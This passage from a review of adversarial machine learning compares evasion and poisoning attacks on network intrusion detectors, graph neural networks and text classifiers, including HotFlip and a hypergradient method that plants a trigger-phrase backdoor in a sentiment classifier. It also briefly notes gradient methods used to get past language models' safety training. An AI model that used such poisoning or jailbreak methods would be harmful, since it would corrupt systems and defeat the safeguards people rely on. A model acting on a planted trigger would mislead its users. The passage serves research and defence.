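This may be why reviews disagree about JSMA. *SoK* (2023), a review of realistic attacks on intrusion detectors, notes that the way JSMA chooses features could preserve the structure of a traffic flow, and that FGSM has no comparable restriction. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021) objects that FGSM puts fractional values into yes-or-no features, and claims that JSMA, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner have the same flaws. Both views are reasonable, because an attacker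 can restrict JSMA to features that they control, but the original algorithm has no rule about which combinations of features are possible.

Numerical features carry the same risk as categories. Three of the ten features that JSMA used most on UNSW-NB15 are the number of bytes a computer sent, the number of packets and the average packet size. A flow with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average packet size of 500 bytes, so an attacker who changes only the average to 800 has described a flow that can't exist. Pacheco and Sun did not report checking their altered records for such conflicts.

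Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often the problem occurs. They ran seven attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, altering only malicious records, and passed the results through a filter. For TCP traffic, the filter works as follows:

1. Round the yes-or-no features to 0 or 1.
2. Check that the record has exactly one protocol.
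3. Check that its service and its connection flag are ones that TCP allows.
4. Discard the record if it fails a check.

Up to 80.3 per cent of the altered records were invalid, depending on the attack. Grini and colleagues used severity to measure an attack's harm to the detector. When they counted only valid records, severity fell by between 52.49 and 99.84 per cent for most attacks. They judged JSMA the most practical because it changes few features, and FGSM, BIM and PGD less suitable because they tend to change all of them. Carlini–Wagner produced the fewest invalid records, probably because many of its changes were so small that rounding removed them.

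These results are strong evidence against taking accuracy figures from unrestricted attacks at face value. But the filter acts only after the attack has finished, so Grini and colleagues' figures measure how often unrestricted attacks happen to produce a valid record, not how vulnerable the detector is. An attacker who considered the rules from the start would use the whole budget on permitted changes and would probably succeed more often. The evasion attack on Android malware took this approach by only adding features.

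The same distinction affects their results for other networks. When they computed FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool on a convolutional network instead of the simpler one, none of the altered records was valid. They take this as a sign that complex models are more robust. It could also mean that the attacks made forbidden changes to the records, and an attack limited to permitted changes might still work.

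The filter may also accept records that no intruder could produce, because as published it checks categories and yes-or-no features but not whether byte counts, packet counts and durations agree with each other. Even a consistent record is useful to an intruder only if the connection still does the intended harm.

Newer attacks enforce the rules during the search. *SoK* describes methods that adjust each feature within the limits of the network and of the type of attack, though they need many queries to the model and knowledge of its features. *NetDiffuser* (2026), which generates altered traffic with a diffusion model, also identifies and enforces the constraints on network data. A comparison of gradient-sign and saliency attacks under the same enforced rules would be more informative than existing comparisons.

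### Label flipping beside FGSM

Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026), in *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, tested poisoning and evasion on the same kind of intrusion detector, a hybrid quantum classifier. The classifier is a small quantum circuit with 24 adjustable settings that an ordinary computer trains. The task was to distinguish normal traffic from attacks that flood a server with requests, using part of the CICIDS2017 dataset. The results cover only this small model and this one task.

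The poisoning attack relabelled some of the malicious training records as normal. It did not use a gradient to choose the records or the changes. Relabelling 5 or 10 per cent of the malicious records had no measurable effect, and the detector still caught every attack in the test set. When the attack relabelled 15 per cent, or 170 records, the detector missed 38.7 per cent of those test attacks.

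Ajmal and colleagues suggest that, above some poisoning rate between 10 and 15 per cent, the wrong labels push every training run to the same poor solution. The five runs at 15 per cent had a mean accuracy of 76.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Training on clean data was already unreliable, with some runs reaching about 92 per cent accuracy and others only about 75. The poisoning may therefore have made a common training failure certain instead of creating a new one.

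For evasion, they compared FGSM with random noise of the same size on two detectors. One detector had 92.2 per cent accuracy and usually gave scores well away from the decision boundary. The other had 86.8 per cent accuracy, but most of its scores were close to the boundary. The table shows the percentage of previously detected attacks that the altered inputs got past each detector:

| Largest change, as a share of the feature's range | FGSM, confident detector | Noise, confident detector | FGSM, hesitant detector | Noise, hesitant detector |
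|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 0 | 0 | 48.9 | 2.0 |
| 3.2% | 0 | 0 | 53.3 | 11.6 |
| 6.4% | 5.0 | 0 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| 15.9% | 71.7 | 3.5 | 91.1 | 26.7 |

Using the gradient helped most when the permitted change was small. FGSM fooled the hesitant detector 24 times as often as noise did at the smallest limit, but only about three times as often at the largest. Ajmal and colleagues also took FGSM inputs from a simulated circuit and ran them on an IBM quantum processor. At the largest limit, 74 per cent of the sample fooled the processor, compared with 70 per cent that fooled the simulation.

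The figures of 71.7 and 38.7 per cent do not establish that evasion is the stronger attack. The evasion figure counts only attacks that the detector caught before the change, while the poisoning figure counts every attack in the test set. There is also no obvious way to equate 15 per cent of the labels with 15.9 per cent of a feature's range. An attacker who used a hypergradient to choose the poisons' labels or features might also have needed fewer poisons.

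The evasion result has a feasibility problem too. Ajmal and colleagues compressed each record's 78 features into four numbers before classification, and FGSM changed those numbers directly. An intruder would still have to find a real connection whose 78 features compress to the altered numbers.

### Edges that are present or absent

A graph consists of nodes, such as scientific papers, and edges between them, such as citations. In *node classification*, a model knows the labels of some nodes and predicts the others. A *graph convolutional network* (GCN) does this by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. An attacker can therefore change the prediction for one paper by altering only other papers.

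The attacker may be able to add or remove edges or change node features. In practice, someone on a social network can create links to other people but usually can't delete a link between two strangers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes NIPA, an attack that stays within this limit by adding fake nodes and connecting them to the graph, though it uses reinforcement learning to choose the connections.

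The *adjacency matrix* records a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge and a 0 for every other pair. A gradient-sign step of 0.1 doesn't work here because it would add a tenth of an edge. The attacker could instead use the gradient only to rank the possible changes, then make the best ones in full. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways this can fail. The gradient may favour increasing an entry that is already 1. It also gives the effect of a tiny change, which may be very different from the effect of changing an entry from 0 to 1. (Huijun Wu, the first author, is not the first author of the test-time adaptation study.)

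Suppose an edge with value a changes the model's output by max(0, 2a − 1). Adding the edge changes a from 0 to 1 and raises the output by 1. But the slope at a = 0 is zero, so an attacker who relied on the slope would ignore this edge.

*Integrated gradients* replace the slope at one point with the average slope along a path. In the example, the slopes at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are 0, 0, 2 and 2, taking the slope at the bend as zero. Their average is 1, the true effect of adding the edge. For a whole graph, Wu and colleagues start the path from an empty matrix when they score removals and from a full matrix when they score additions. All the entries change together along the path, so each edge's score only estimates that edge's effect. They used about 20 points on the path in one example, and more for nodes near the decision boundary.

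Applying this repair to both attacks gives *IG-FGSM*, which averages the gradient of the loss, and *IG-JSMA*, which averages the gradient of a class's predicted probability. Each then flips the highest-scoring edges or features, up to a set number of flips.

When the data can only be 0 or 1 and the budget counts changes, a gradient-sign attack and a saliency attack are almost the same. In this form, FGSM no longer changes every feature, as it did on images, and untargeted JSMA lowers the probability p of the current class. For a single correctly classified node, the loss is −log p. Its plain gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by −1/p, so both attacks should rank the changes in the same order. Only the averaging along a path can make their rankings differ.

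Wu and colleagues report results for IG-JSMA but not for IG-FGSM. They attacked 100 nodes in each of three graphs, two of scientific papers (Cora and Citeseer) and one of political blogs. Plain JSMA left 4, 6 and 4 per cent of the nodes correctly classified, and IG-JSMA left 0, 1 and 1 per cent. The improvement is consistent but small because the plain gradient, though it can mislead an attacker at 0 and 1, was already enough to fool nearly every node. In a separate test on 40 nodes from each of the two citation graphs, plain FGSM left 2.5 per cent correctly classified.

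These tests also count as poisoning, although the attacks look like evasion. Wu and colleagues chose the flips using a trained model with fixed parameters, then retrained the model on the altered graph before measuring the damage. Node classifiers are usually trained on the whole graph, including unlabeled nodes, so a change near a test node also changes the training data. This is another case in which an attacker can poison a model without computing gradients through training.

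The attacks tended to add edges between nodes that shared few features. Before training, Wu and colleagues therefore removed every edge between nodes that shared none. On Cora, this raised accuracy on the 40 attacked nodes from 2.5 to 62.5 per cent under FGSM and from 0 to 75 per cent under IG-JSMA. Accuracy on the clean graph hardly changed. With the defence in place, IG-JSMA was less damaging than FGSM on Cora, though neither attack was designed to avoid the filter.

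### Metattack

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy across a whole graph can compute how training will respond to each edge. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, do this with the *meta-gradient*, their name for a hypergradient with respect to the graph. They treat the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training procedure and differentiate back through all the training steps. Their attack, known as Metattack, repeats these steps:

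1. Train a simplified two-layer GCN on the current graph.
2. Compute how the loss after training would change with each entry of the adjacency matrix.
3. Reverse the sign for existing edges, since the attacker can only remove them.
4. Flip the edge with the highest score that the limits allow.

For example, suppose the derivative of the final loss is 0.3 for a missing edge and −0.5 and 0.4 for two existing edges. Their scores are 0.3, 0.5 and −0.4. Metattack removes the edge with a score of 0.5, then trains again before choosing the next flip. Choosing one flip at a time keeps the search manageable, since Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes and testing every combination of even a few flips would be impractical.

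The budget limits the number of flipped edges. The attack also can't leave a node without edges or noticeably change how many nodes have one edge, two edges and so on. These rules are meant to keep the attack hidden, so they don't guarantee that an attacker could make the changes.

The attacker doesn't know the correct labels of the test nodes and so can't measure the loss on them. Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes. One is the loss on the labelled training nodes, which they chose because a model with a high training error will probably also do badly on other nodes. The other is the loss on the remaining nodes, using a model's predictions as their labels. In the main setting, the attacker sees the entire graph and the known labels but knows nothing about the victim's model.

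Metattack consistently reduced the accuracy of GCNs with small changes to the graph, and the same changes also reduced the accuracy of a different graph-learning method. In some cases, the GCN did worse than a simple model that ignored the edges.

Zügner and Günnemann also describe a version that takes less computation because it treats the trained parameters as constant, which reduces the meta-gradient to an ordinary input gradient. Metattack corrects that gradient for how the trained parameters change with the input, but still estimates the effect of a complete flip from the slope at 0 or 1, while IG-JSMA corrects for the size of the flip but treats the parameters as constant. Wu and colleagues didn't test Metattack, and the two attacks have different goals, so we can't tell from the published results which correction matters more.

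### Word substitution

Neural networks turn each word into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. A gradient-sign step would move every embedding slightly, usually to a point that corresponds to no word. Kulynych and colleagues add that even when the change can be turned back into words, the resulting sentence may not have plausible grammar or meaning.

HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues presented in 2018, uses the gradient to choose between real replacements. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a word's embedding, replacing that word changes the loss by roughly

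g · (new embedding − old embedding)

Suppose the word "good" has the embedding (1, 0.2), and the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding is g = (0.5, −1). Replacing "good" with "decent", at (0.8, −0.4), should raise the loss by about 0.5. Replacing it with "fine", at (1.1, 0.3), should lower the loss by 0.05, so the attacker prefers "decent". One backward pass gives the gradients for every position in the sentence. With 20 words and a vocabulary of 10,000, the attacker can score about 200,000 replacements without running the model on each one.

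Like a saliency-map attack, HotFlip makes a few large changes where they seem to matter most. Its estimate of each change's effect has the same weakness as a plain gradient on a graph, because it uses the slope at one point to predict the effect of a complete replacement. The attacker can reduce the risk of a poor choice by keeping several promising sentences at each step and making further changes to each.

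Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked classifiers that read text one character at a time, and found that a few changes, which often look like typing errors, greatly lowered accuracy. When they adapted the attack to whole words, they restricted which words could replace each other, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers have also used gradients to find inputs that get past the safety training of language models.

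The same kind of substitution works for training data if the attacker replaces the input gradient with a hypergradient. In 2021, Wallace and colleagues used this method to make a classifier give a chosen answer whenever a text contained a certain phrase. They simulated one training step on a poisoned sentence, measured the loss on texts containing the phrase, and differentiated that loss back through the step to get a gradient for each word in the poisoned sentence. They then used these gradients to choose replacement words, as in HotFlip.

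With 50 poisoned examples in its training data, a sentiment classifier often labeled texts mentioning James Bond as positive. The poisoned examples didn't contain the name, so a developer couldn't find them by searching for it. The attack simulates one training step, which is cruder than the two steps simulated in MetaPoison.

### Results across domains

The table lists these results with some of the earlier ones on photographs, malware and faces. Rows with the same letter come from the same experiment and use the same measure, so they can be compared. Rows with a dash can't be ranked against any other row. In groups A and B, the attacks changed different amounts of each record, so the results compare them at the chosen settings, not at equal amounts of change. None of those traffic results includes a check that the altered records could exist.

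| Domain | Stage | Method | Budget or change made | Result | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, UNSW-NB15 | Evasion | JSMA | 11% of features | Accuracy from 72% to 38% | A |
| Traffic, UNSW-NB15 | Evasion | FGSM | 78% of features | Accuracy from 72% to 39% | A |
| Traffic, UNSW-NB15 | Evasion | Carlini–Wagner | 65% of features | Accuracy from 72% to 21% | A |
| Traffic, Bot-IoT | Evasion | FGSM | 52% of features | Accuracy from 90% to 37% | B |
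| Traffic, Bot-IoT | Evasion | Carlini–Wagner | 65% of features | Accuracy from 90% to 43% | B |
| Traffic, CICIDS2017 | Evasion | FGSM, confident detector | 15.9% of each compressed feature's range | 71.7% of previously detected attacks missed | – |
| Traffic, CICIDS2017 | Poisoning | Label flipping, no gradient | 15% of attack labels | 38.7% of all attacks missed | – |
| Graph, Cora | Poisoning | JSMA, plain gradient | Flipped edges and features | 4% of attacked nodes still correct | C |
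| Graph, Cora | Poisoning | IG-JSMA | Flipped edges and features | 0% of attacked nodes still correct | C |
| Graphs | Poisoning | Metattack | Limited number of flipped edges | Sometimes worse than ignoring all edges | – |
| Text | Evasion | HotFlip | A few substitutions | Large fall in accuracy | – |
| Text | Poisoning | Hypergradient through one step | 50 training examples | Chosen answer often follows the phrase | – |
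| Photographs, CIFAR-10 | Poisoning | Class-targeted PGD | Every training image | Accuracy from 94.56% to 6.25% | D |
| Photographs, CIFAR-10 | Poisoning | FGSM | Every training image | Accuracy from 94.56% to 76.35% | D |
| Android malware | Evasion | Input gradient, weakly regularised SVM | 5 added features | 98% of malicious apps missed | – |
| Faces | Poisoning | Hypergradient from a surrogate | 20% of the training set | Neural networks' error up to 34% | – |
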